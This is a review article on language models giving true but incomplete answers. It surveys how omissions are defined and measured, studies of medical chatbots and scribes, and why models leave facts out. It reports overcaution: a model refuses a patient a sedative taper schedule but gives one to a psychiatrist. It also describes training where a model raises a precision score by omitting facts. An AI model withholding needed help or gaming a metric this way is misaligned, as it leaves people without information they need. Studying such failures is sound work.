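# Plausible but incomplete answers from language models, and how evaluators outside the field can catch them

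## What a plausible but incomplete answer is

A plausible but incomplete answer contains only true statements but omits a fact that would change what the reader does. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give such answers in everyday use. Doctors, salespeople and company directors did so long before them, so law and accounting already have usable definitions of a missing fact that matters.

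Computer scientists have given the problem far less attention than "hallucination", the usual word for a model's untrue or invented statements. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter did a quick search of the 2025 papers from two large conferences on language processing and found 160 that mentioned hallucination and one that mentioned omission. Yet Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, compared medical advice from 24 AI systems with specialists' ratings and found that omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Reiter knew of no comparable finding outside medicine, though he lists reports of serious omissions in translation, weather forecasts and coding help.

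### Omission, commission error, material fact

An omission is missing information that a good answer to the question needs. A commission error is a false, altered or invented statement in the answer. Wu and colleagues apply the same distinction to recommended actions, where leaving out an appropriate action is an omission and recommending an inappropriate one is a commission error. One answer can contain both kinds of error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies, with experts' help, the mistakes of systems that answer questions about scholarly papers, applies both codes in such cases.

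"Needs" is the difficult word in the first definition, because no answer contains everything true about its subject. A missing fact counts as an omission only if it is a material fact, meaning one that would change what a reasonable reader concludes or does.

Courts have applied tests of this kind to real omissions. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes. Women in her position face a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal delivery. Her doctor did not routinely mention this because the chance of grave injury to the baby was very small. The complication occurred, and the child has serious disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably think it important, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient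 would. It declined to set a percentage. The doctor also explained that she kept quiet because women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which is strong evidence that the risk was material.

Commercial law and accounting use similar tests. Article 7 of the European Union's directive on *Unfair Commercial Practices* treats an omission as misleading when the average consumer needs the information in that context and is likely to make a different decision without it. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements*, guidance for companies that prepare financial statements, has a lower threshold. It treats information as material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence investors' and lenders' decisions, even if it would not change those decisions by itself. The definition used here is closer to the European rule because it uses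 the words "would change". It keeps the list of required facts short but misses facts that matter only in combination.

All these tests depend on what the reader is trying to do. Someone who asks what year a painkiller came on the market needs only the date, but someone about to take it may need a warning about the liver more than anything else. A short answer can therefore properly leave out a great deal. The European rule allows for limits of space and time, and the IFRS Foundation lets a company skip even a disclosure on a list of "minimum requirements" if it is immaterial. Adding more can also cause problems, because the caveat that matters may get buried among the others. Reiter points out that unimportant content can make a text less useful, and the accounting definition treats obscuring a material fact the same as omitting it.

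What an answer needs to include also depends on which reader it is for. The IFRS Foundation gives the example of twenty investors with equal stakes, one of whom wants to know what the company spends in a certain town because he runs another business there. The company need not tell him, since the information does not matter to investors as a group. A doctor in the position of the *Montgomery* case, however, has one patient and owes that patient an answer that fits. A chatbot is in something like the doctor's position, but a person grading hundreds of its answers is closer to the company's and has to decide in advance what a typical asker needs.

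### An illustration: paracetamol for a cold

In an invented example, an adult with a cold asks whether they may take 1 g of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) four times a day. The answer is yes, with at least four hours between doses and no more than four doses in 24 hours.

That is correct. NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* gives the same schedule of two 500 mg tablets four times in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. To check whether the answer is also complete, a grader needs a required-fact list. This is a written list of the facts an answer to this question must contain, and it is fixed before grading. The list for this question is based on British guidance and has five items.

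1. The maximum for an adult is 4 g in 24 hours, which is eight 500 mg tablets.
2. At least four hours must pass between doses.
3. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and the person must not take them as well.
4. People who weigh under 50 kg, have a liver or kidney condition, or drink heavily should ask a pharmacist or doctor first.
5. Anyone who takes too much needs medical advice urgently, even if they feel well.

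The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* supports the first two items and warns against combining paracetamol with cold and flu remedies that contain it. NHS Fife (2025) adds that cough and cold preparations often contain it. The fourth item shows why a list needs checking against a source. Someone writing from memory could easily stop at low body weight and liver disease, but the NHS also lists kidney conditions, heavy drinking and a past allergic reaction to the drug. For the fifth, *Statutory warnings for all medicines containing paracetamol*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), sets out the wording that packs must carry, which tells people to talk to a doctor at once if they take too much, because serious liver damage can be delayed. The NHS page says a single extra dose is unlikely to cause problems, but it directs anyone who has exceeded the dose on the packet to the NHS urgent advice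 line.

The NHS also advises against taking paracetamol for more than three days unless a doctor says so. The list leaves this out because the question is about a day's dose. But colds often last longer than three days, so another author could reasonably add this advice as a sixth item.

The answer contains the first two facts and lacks the other three. The third is probably the most urgent for this asker, since people with colds are the ones who buy cold remedies. Someone could follow the answer exactly, also take a hot lemon drink that contains paracetamol, and exceed the daily maximum without knowing it.

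### False, refused and one-sided answers

If the answer had allowed six doses in 24 hours, that would be a commission error, and anyone could find it by checking that sentence against the NHS page. The incomplete answer has no such sentence to check, because it never claims that cold remedies are safe to add.

Still, the reader will probably believe something close to that. Philosophers of language call what a speaker conveys beyond the literal sentence an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, she replies that she has to work, and he rightly takes her to mean that she isn't going. If she is going, she has misled him, even if she does have to work. Similarly, a plain "yes" to an adult with a cold suggests that no further condition applies.

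In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court drew a related distinction between pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing, and half-truths, where a speaker tells the truth only up to a point and leaves out a critical qualification. Macquarie stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and its public offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap on sulfur. The court held that the securities rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. By that definition, the paracetamol answer is a half-truth, and its effect on the person taking the tablets is the same whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Most omissions that concern evaluators are also half-truths, because the answer nearly always contains a statement that the missing fact would have qualified.

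A refusal also leaves out facts, but the asker can see that they are missing. If the model had declined to discuss doses and suggested a pharmacist, all five items would be missing, and the asker would know to look elsewhere. The difference is less clear when a model refuses one part of a question and answers the rest. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who takes 6 mg a day of the sedative alprazolam, has ten days' supply left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. The patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule, though it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the same case was presented as a psychiatrist's question, the model gave a schedule all five times.

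Gringras scores harm from omission (0 to 4) separately from harm from commission (0 to 3), so an answer's caution on one measure cannot hide its failure on the other. Answers to the patient's version averaged 2.0 for omission, and answers to the psychiatrist's version averaged 0.2. These averages warrant some caution because Claude Opus graded its own answers and the two prompts differed in more than the asker's profession. When a separate model judged the answers, the average gap for Opus across all the paired cases was only 0.06 points.

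One-sided answers are a special case of incompleteness. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes answers that are accurate but leave out more important facts from answers that present a single view where the evidence conflicts. The paracetamol answer is the first kind, because no official source disputes the missing warnings. An answer of the second kind lacks the opposing evidence and can be fixed by reporting the disagreement.

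### Factual precision and factual recall

Factual precision is the share of an answer's statements that are true. Factual recall, which many papers call completeness or coverage, is the share of the required facts that the answer states. The paracetamol answer has perfect precision and poor recall. In medicine, Wu and colleagues connect precision with avoiding commission errors and recall with avoiding omissions.

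Researchers have mostly measured precision, which is easier to measure than recall. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a grader splits the answer into single claims, searches for relevant web documents, and checks each claim against them. The claims to check are already in the answer, whereas measuring recall requires a second text that holds what the answer should have contained. Dejl and colleagues think it practically impossible to settle on a definite set of facts that a response should include, so they assume a fixed collection of background texts and count how many of the relevant facts in it appear in the answer. A list of required facts, selected in advance, serves the same purpose.

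### Where an omission slips through an evaluation

Most evaluations of language models have the same parts. Researchers assemble a question set and collect a model's answers. An evaluator, either a person or a model judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output), examines each answer. A metric turns those judgements into a score for each answer, and the average score is the figure people quote.

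The answers may also come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model then writes an answer from them. Chatbots that answer from a company's files or a web search commonly work this way.

Omissions can escape notice early in an evaluation. If the questions ask only for single facts, such as the maximum daily dose, the answers have little room to be incomplete, so the evaluation will reveal little about omissions. In a retrieval system, the search may fetch the passage on dosage but miss the one on cold remedies. A grader who then compares the answer with the fetched text will find no discrepancy. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own metrics, which count only the facts in the background texts.

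*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) calls omission in mental health a "silent" failure, because a response can be coherent and empathetic and still lack the safety advice the person needed. Model judges often do reference-free grading, with no correct answer or list of required facts to compare against. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) includes a judge prompt of this type, which supplies the user's prompt, the response, a definition of omission and a scale from 1 to 10. The judge has to identify what is missing without further guidance.

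A checklist helps, but a grader's overall verdict can still contradict it. Gringras had Claude Opus grade each critical action separately and also name the reason for any failure. One of the options was that the response had addressed every action. Claude Opus chose that option for 329 responses, but for 98 of them it had also marked at least one action as missed.

The checklist may itself be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports experiments in which a model reviewed answer keys containing planted errors. In one set of tests, the model caught wrongly added entries at a rate 28 percentage points above chance, but recovered missing entries at only 4 points above chance.

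The paracetamol answer gets full marks on a metric that measures only precision, because both of its statements are true. A longer answer with all the warnings would also get full marks, so the score can't distinguish the two. Deleting a true sentence from an entirely true answer never lowers its precision, as long as at least one statement remains to check.

Averaging can hide a gap that the evaluator found. If a hundred questions each require five facts, average recall is 80 percent when every answer lacks one fact, and also when eighty answers are complete and twenty contain none of the required facts. Answers with no claims to check also distort average precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that a method called FAITH has an average precision of 0.101 on one question set when answers without claims count as zero, and 0.781 when they are excluded.

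## How often model answers leave out material facts

In medicine, where researchers have done most of the counting, omissions usually outnumber false statements in model answers. Published estimates of the share of answers with a serious omission range from close to zero to half (for one chatbot), partly because the studies count different things.

### Advice to doctors

The most detailed study is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), by Wu and colleagues. It uses 100 real cases from 2023 and 2024, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor at Stanford wrote to a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details such as ages and lab values to protect the patients' identities. Specialists also approved ten small variations on each case that should not change the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

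The researchers built a list of actions for each case by asking eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate ones, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249. For a simple urinary infection, the appropriate actions might be a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an omission, which is severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. Gemini models then matched each answer to the list, and their matches agreed with the physicians' about as closely as the physicians' matches agreed with one another.

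The main results cover 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. In the July 2026 version of the study, depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases had an error with the potential for severe harm, usually an omission. Reiter quotes an earlier version, in which 23 percent of cases had severe errors and 76 percent of those errors were omissions. The clinical search tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up a larger share of the severe errors in the weaker systems.

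A system that recommended nothing would have made severe errors in 37 percent of cases. Those errors could only be omissions, so a severe omission was possible in only 37 percent of cases. The worst model's rate of 24.6 percent looks considerably worse when compared with that share than with all cases, although it includes some commission errors.

These figures describe the harm that could result if a doctor followed the answer as though it were complete, not rates of actual injury. The automatic grader often marked an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor with a narrow question may not expect the answer to cover. Still, Wu and colleagues report that their conclusions and rankings largely held when they excluded particular categories of action, including counselling.

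### Answers to patients

Several smaller studies have tested chatbots on questions that patients ask. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek in July 2026. They asked each chatbot 15 questions about rectal prolapse, a condition in which the rectum slips out of place. They had already prepared a checklist for each question from clinical guidelines. Two colorectal specialists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

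None of the 75 answers contained a substantive factual error, and 69 were fully accurate. The median answer covered 91.7 percent of its checklist. The checklists for ten questions included critical information, meaning information that could affect when a patient seeks care, how doctors diagnose the problem or which treatment the patient chooses. Six of the 50 answers to those questions left some of it out.

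Five of the six critical omissions came from DeepSeek, affecting half of its eligible answers. DeepSeek was also the least accurate, with 10 of its 15 answers fully accurate against 14 or 15 for each of the others, and it had the lowest median on DISCERN, a standard scale for the quality of health information. Two broader scores did not reflect the problem. DeepSeek's median completeness was 90 percent, the same as Gemini's, and all five chatbots had a median of 4 out of 5 for overall quality. One answer per question is too little to rank the chatbots, and no difference between any two of them in critical omissions remained significant after statistical correction. But none of the 75 answers contained a serious false statement, so checking only for those would have missed every critical omission.

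Hang, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test the same month in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (2026). They put 30 questions to ChatGPT-5.5 Instant, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao. A physician and a senior nurse found crucial information missing from 8 of the 90 answers (8.9 percent). Six answers had factual inaccuracies and five had invented or unsupported content.

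The answers generally gave the basic facts but left out more specific ones. DeepSeek did not mention that people at high risk should consider endoscopic screening even if they have no symptoms. Neither ChatGPT nor Doubao mentioned the CPS score, a tumour measurement that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. Doubao advised a patient to ask a doctor about survival but gave no figures for any stage of the disease. Of the eight incomplete answers, three were about diagnosis. That is 20 percent of the 15 diagnosis answers, though one more or one fewer would change the rate a lot.

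*Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 deficiencies in 60 answers about pulmonary contusion, or bruising of the lung. The researchers asked GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Doubao 20 questions each in August 2026. Of the deficiencies, 52 percent were omissions and 25 percent were hallucinations. This study deserves less weight than the other two. The researchers discarded one rater's quality scores because the rater had used the wrong scale, and a replacement rescored the answers. They also counted a simplified explanation of how the injury develops as an omission, though few patients would act differently if given a fuller one.

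### Clinical notes and summaries

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits by human reviewers, published in 2024 and 2025, in which omissions made up between 54 and 86.3 percent of all errors. This share does not measure how many notes had an omission. It can also rise when a newer model makes fewer false statements but just as many omissions.

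A related study by the same group comes closer to giving an omission rate per note. It tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information. Because the 31.3 percent covers failures of every kind, the rate for omissions alone can be no higher.

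Physicians reviewing summaries of existing records also reported omissions more often than errors. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries in August and September 2024. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or errors 5 times.

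That tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only about 6,000 words of notes and summary combined, so some facts never reached the model. But the reviewers counted the 27 complaints about this limit separately. In other cases, the tool left out facts that were in the notes it summarised. One summary didn't mention that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes did.

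### How clinicians compare

Doctors leave things out too, and studies differ on whether they do so more or less than models. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, examined ward round records that senior physicians had written for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each wrote a new set from the patients' earlier notes. Three emergency physicians then counted the errors in each record without knowing who or what had written it.

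GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record and DeepSeek 1.62, compared with 0.68 for the physicians. Fabrications were about equally rare in all three sets, at 0.24 to 0.28 per record. The models typically left out changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations, while the physicians tended to leave out minor findings from scans. The paper reports the same test statistic for omissions as for overall quality, which is probably a copying error, but with 256 records in each set, the gap in omissions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

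DeepSeek still received the highest average score for overall quality, slightly ahead of the physicians. The graders evidently gave its strengths, such as listing alternative diagnoses, more weight than the omissions they counted.

In a Kenyan study, raters found fewer critical omissions in language models' answers than in doctors'. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' answers to 507 written cases from nurses with those of five models available in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3. Six family physicians rated the answers blind. On a five-point scale where a higher score means fewer critical omissions, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

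The conditions mostly favoured the models. Just over half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and the doctors wrote by hand, typically for 10 to 15 minutes per case. The researchers prompted the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. But the researchers had removed 231 incomplete or low-quality handwritten answers from the larger pool, which helped the doctors. The models did about as well as the doctors at avoiding irrelevant content, so the panel did not see the models' fuller answers as padded.

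Differences between the clinicians may explain why the two studies disagree. In China, senior physicians were documenting patients on their own wards, while in Kenya, mostly inexperienced doctors were advising on patients they had never seen. A model can plausibly do worse than the first group and better than the second.

In a trial included in NOHARM, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each and let them consult GPT-5.4 on some of them. Physicians with access to the model scored higher than those using conventional resources, but lower than many AI systems working alone. These physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. Adding all of the model's recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the model's advice alone, so the physicians must also have thought of things that the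 model had missed.

Human notes can be just as incomplete as AI ones, and omissions can also be their main fault. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the collection with 53 notes, missing facts made up 56 percent of all discrepancies, large and small. Comparison with a transcript is, however, a demanding standard for a concise note.

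### Outside medicine

Figures from other fields are scarce. Reiter mentions a company that considers omissions the biggest problem with language models on a legal task, but he gives no rate. Omission was nearly absent from the 2025 conference papers he searched, which may explain why there are so few figures. In a copy of the field's main archive from early 2024, papers on hallucination outnumbered those on omission by only about five to one, so omissions seem to have received relatively less attention since then. But a keyword search misses papers that call the problem poor coverage or incompleteness, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

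*Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) measures how often newer models leave out material facts on everyday tasks. The 157 tasks cover cybersecurity, technical troubleshooting, step-by-step procedures, decisions and summarising information. Each comes in English, in Bengali and in a mixture of the two. Roy fixed the list of required facts for each task before running any model. A fact counted as critical if leaving it out would by itself create a material safety risk, defeat the task, prevent a key decision or seriously distort the conclusion.

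GPT-5.4 graded 1,413 answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and two much smaller open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. The average rate of critical omissions was between 0 and 3 percent for every combination of model and language. A human reviewer checked 81 of GPT-5.4's decisions on critical facts and agreed in 79 cases about whether the fact was missing.

This is good evidence that models don't leave out critical facts in every field at the rates seen in medicine. But Roy counts a fact as omitted only if the answer doesn't address it at all. If an answer gives a safeguard without its condition, the fact counts as "insufficient". The missing condition can itself be a material fact. For example, an answer that says paracetamol is safe at 4 g a day addresses the maximum dose but leaves out what someone with liver disease needs to know.

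The small models' omission rates are noticeably higher when facts covered partially or insufficiently are counted along with those left out entirely. In English, Gemma omitted 5 of 348 critical facts, covered 5 partially and covered 26 insufficiently, or about 10 percent in total, compared with 7 percent for Qwen and 2 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. In Bengali, the rates were 16 percent for Gemma, 14 percent for Qwen and 2 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The strongest model did well under either definition, but Roy collected only one answer per task and language from each model.

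### Why the rates are not comparable

Hang and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation on clinical guidelines that found omission rates as high as 97 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 46 percent for GPT-4.1. Their own study found a rate of 8.9 percent. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but a gap that wide almost certainly also reflects differences in what each study counted. The table shows how much the studies described above vary in what they counted.

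| Study | Source of the required facts | Omission figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Physicians' ratings of actions suggested by models | 2.9 to 24.6% of cases with a severe error, mostly omissions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Checklist from guidelines | 12% of eligible answers with a critical omission |
| Hang and colleagues | Guidelines, as the graders applied them | 8.9% of answers missing crucial information |
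| Xu and colleagues | Guidelines and current practice | 52% of all deficiencies |
| Zhu and colleagues | The patient's earlier notes | 1.45 and 1.62 omissions per record |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | Graders' judgement | 4.16 to 4.68 out of 5, where higher is better |
| Kahl and colleagues | Whatever physicians chose to mention | 46 comments on 147 summaries |
| Roy | List derived from each prompt | 0 to 3% of critical facts |

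The source of the required facts limits which omissions a study can find. The actions in NOHARM came from eight language models, so an action that none of them suggested probably never reached the physicians who did the rating. In the poisoning study, a fact had to be in the patient's earlier notes for its absence to count as an omission. The physicians who commented on chart summaries could report only the gaps they noticed, so 46 is a minimum.

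Graders also disagree about which omissions are serious. Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same details, and the models agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though for a different pair of models and a different set of details. A word like "crucial" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study defines it. NOHARM requires three physicians to agree that an omission is severe, so it reports fewer severe omissions than a study with a single grader would for the same answers.

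Finally, the studies differed in how long answers could be. The Kenyan doctors had 15 minutes to write theirs by hand, while Roy allowed each model tens of thousands of words. Scores also depended on the instructions. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete answers of about 200 or 500 words, the general models scored better than without that request, and the clinical search tools scored worse. A longer answer does not necessarily contain more of what the reader needs. In Roy's English tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol covered more of the critical facts than any other model, although its answers were the shortest, with a median of 255 words against 598 for Qwen and 486 for Gemma.

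## Why models leave facts out

A model can leave a fact out for several reasons, and more than one can affect the same answer. A search may fail to retrieve the fact, or the model may have it and not use it. The model may also settle on a short answer from the start, sometimes because of an instruction unrelated to content. Training can also lead to shorter answers by rewarding a model for saying less.

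### The search misses the fact

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system divides its documents into passages, ranks them by their similarity to the question, and gives the model only the top few. If a warning is in a lower-ranked passage, the model doesn't receive it but still writes a fluent answer, and the reader cannot tell that a passage is missing.

The *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, a troubleshooting guide from LlamaIndex, which makes software for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), describes how models leave facts out when splitting a document separates related information. The answers are incomplete even though the documents contain everything needed, and they improve dramatically when someone supplies the right text by hand.

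Models are especially likely to leave facts out when a question has several parts. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot searches a leaflet that has three passages on paracetamol doses and one on cold remedies, and sends three of them to the model. If someone asks how much they can take for a cold, all three may be about doses, so the model won't see the one on cold remedies. LlamaIndex suggests having the software split a complex question into simpler ones and search for each separately. That works well when the question states its parts. But the person with a cold doesn't know that their question also involves other medicines, and the software may not detect this either.

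The search can also go wrong because the question is very short, because its wording differs from the documents', or because a filter limits the search to the wrong files. Fetching more passages helps only up to a point, because a model can overlook relevant text when it receives too much at once, and some systems have a hard limit, like the chart review tool that could handle only about 6,000 words. LlamaIndex's checklist is useful for finding a fault, but it gives no figures for how common each one is.

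### The model has the fact but doesn't use it

Models can leave out relevant facts even when the prompt supplies them. Dejl and colleagues gave five open models 500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question came with summaries of three relevant web pages, and the prompt told the model to write a comprehensive answer from them. Average scores for coverage of the relevant facts ranged from 66 to 83 percent across the five models and two metrics.

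The models left out between a sixth and a third of the relevant facts, even though they were given the text and told to be thorough. Many of those facts were probably minor, since the metrics count every fact relevant to the question, not just those that would change a reader's decision. The metrics are also sometimes wrong. When the researchers checked 50 results from each by hand, using different questions, 88 percent were fully correct for one metric and 66 percent for the other. The more accurate metric gave the higher coverage scores (73 to 83 percent), which is some reason to prefer those scores.

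One-sided answers can arise in the same way. Suppose two sources report that a supplement shortens colds and a third reports no effect. A model can write a confident paragraph in which every sentence is supported by the first two sources. The reader won't learn about the disagreement, which might have persuaded them not to buy the supplement. Dejl and colleagues used collections of contradictory texts to test whether their metrics could detect one-sided answers, but they did not measure how often models produce them.

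A model can also ignore the supplied text and answer from what it learned in training. LlamaIndex lists overly generic answers as one symptom. These answers can be hard to spot because general advice on a familiar subject is usually correct and lacks only the details specific to the document.

Sometimes a model withholds information it has. Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing alprazolam when a psychiatrist asked but not when a patient did, so missing information can't explain the omission.

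### The model settles on a shorter answer

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed that trivial style instructions can make models leave out a lot of content. They wrote 40 prompts, ten each for explanations, practical advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. They added one of eight constraints to each prompt, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Others banned colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or linking words such as "however", and two combined the comma ban with another ban.

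None of these constraints requires a model to leave out any facts. But when GPT-4o compared each constrained answer with an unconstrained one, it rated the constrained answers less comprehensive for all seven models. The table shows the average change in that rating. For three models, it also shows the change for the base version, which is the model before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is further training on questions and good answers that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

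| Model | Change after instruction tuning | Change in the base version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17% | −11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −26% | −8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −35% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B | −38% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | −38% | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48% | +7% |

The researchers report an overall loss of 14 to 48 percent. The 14 percent figure comes from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated Mistral's loss as smaller. Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering also compared answers from three of the models, without knowing which answers were constrained. They rated the constrained answers 17 to 47 percent lower on comprehensiveness.

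The shortened answers still made sense. Asked how vaccines work, Qwen-2.5 normally wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. When it had to avoid the word "the", it wrote one 55-word paragraph saying that vaccines introduce weakened or dead microorganisms and that the body then makes antibodies. Apart from the missing "the", little would make a reader suspect that the model could have written much more. GPT-4o-mini's grades also reflected far less of the loss when it graded answers one at a time.

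To check whether the constrained answers had lost content, the researchers had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unconstrained answer, usually 11 to 20, and look for them in the constrained version. Across eight prompts and three models, the constrained answers contained 49.8 percent of the claims.

That figure probably overstates the loss, because all 192 comparisons set an unconstrained answer against a constrained one, and two unconstrained answers to the same question will also differ somewhat. When the researchers banned lists, Mistral's answers stayed about as long as before and GPT-4o rated them only 3 percent less comprehensive, but only 59 percent of the original claims remained. Mistral had presumably replaced many of the others with different claims, which doesn't help a reader who needed one of the missing facts.

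#### Evidence that the models could have said more

The researchers call this a planning failure: the model can write a full answer under the constraint but doesn't plan one. Their best evidence comes from tests in which models wrote freely first and then rewrote the result under the constraint. Across ten prompts and two constraints, Llama kept 49 percent of its normal length when it had to obey the constraint from the start and 96 percent when it rewrote a free answer. Mistral went from 52 to 91 percent and Qwen-2.5 from 13 to 59 percent. Qwen's rewritten vaccine answer had 323 words and included all seven steps.

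This shows that the models could write much longer answers, although Qwen still struggled without commas. The experiment is limited because it measured words rather than claims, and because the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which may account for some of the recovery.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of five models at the end of the prompt, before the models began to answer. They used a simple statistical method to predict the length of each answer from this activity, and the predictions explained 51 to 94 percent of the variation in length. The same method could not predict answer length in two base models.

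The evidence from the model's internals is weaker than it looks, because a method that only detected whether a prompt contained a constraint would predict answer length quite well. Two thirds of the prompts in this test contained one, and constrained answers were much shorter. For Qwen-2.5, the predictions already explained 77 percent of the variation in length at the earliest layer the researchers examined. The rewriting experiment is more convincing because changing how the model produces the answer restores the length.

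#### The role of instruction tuning

The base models showed no systematic loss. GPT-4o preferred their unconstrained answers in 45 to 59 percent of comparisons, close to chance, and the Qwen base model did slightly better with constraints. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's thoroughness depend on a few familiar answer formats, so the model gives a minimal answer when a constraint blocks one of them.

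That is a plausible explanation for Qwen, where the difference between the two versions is 55 percentage points. For Mistral it is only 6 points, and banning "the" hurt the base version slightly more than the tuned one. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unconstrained answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned versions.

Companies often give their chatbots standing instructions about style. The researchers tested four such instructions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A strictly professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 13 percent for Llama and 20 percent for Qwen. Legal-style hedging, with words such as "may" and "might", reduced it by 26 and 27 percent. Banning openers such as "Certainly!" reduced it by 18 percent for Llama and 40 percent for Qwen, whose answers shrank from 448 words to 113. Plain language had the largest effect,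 at 33 and 50 percent, though some of that reduction was intentional because the instruction banned technical terms.

Users normally can't see these instructions, so they have no reason to suspect that an answer in a formal tone contains fewer facts. It is unclear whether current models behave the same way, because most of the seven models were small or old, and none was a leading model of 2026. Larger size alone didn't prevent the loss, though, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more facts than the 8-billion one.

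### Training can reward saying less

Developers can train a model to make fewer false statements by rewarding factual precision, the share of its statements that are true. Longer answers tend to be less precise. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports a precision of about 94.5 percent for 100-word biographies and 90.5 percent for those of around 500 words. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out the statements least likely to be true, even if the reader needs them.

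In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the trade-off between an answer's precision and the number of facts it includes. They had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each training question, then trained it on the most precise one. Across six sets of test questions, precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, while the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The training also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so selecting precise answers may not explain the whole drop.

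Chen and colleagues report more mixed results from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. They say that rewarding factuality alone led to much shorter answers, but in their published comparison, the version trained with only a factuality reward averaged 30.0 supported facts, more than the original model.

The formula probably explains this. The reward was the number of true statements divided by one more than the total number of statements. An answer whose only statement is true therefore scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty statements, all true, scores 0.98. The extra one prevents division by zero, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that it also favours answers with more statements. The published comparison therefore doesn't test a reward for precision alone.

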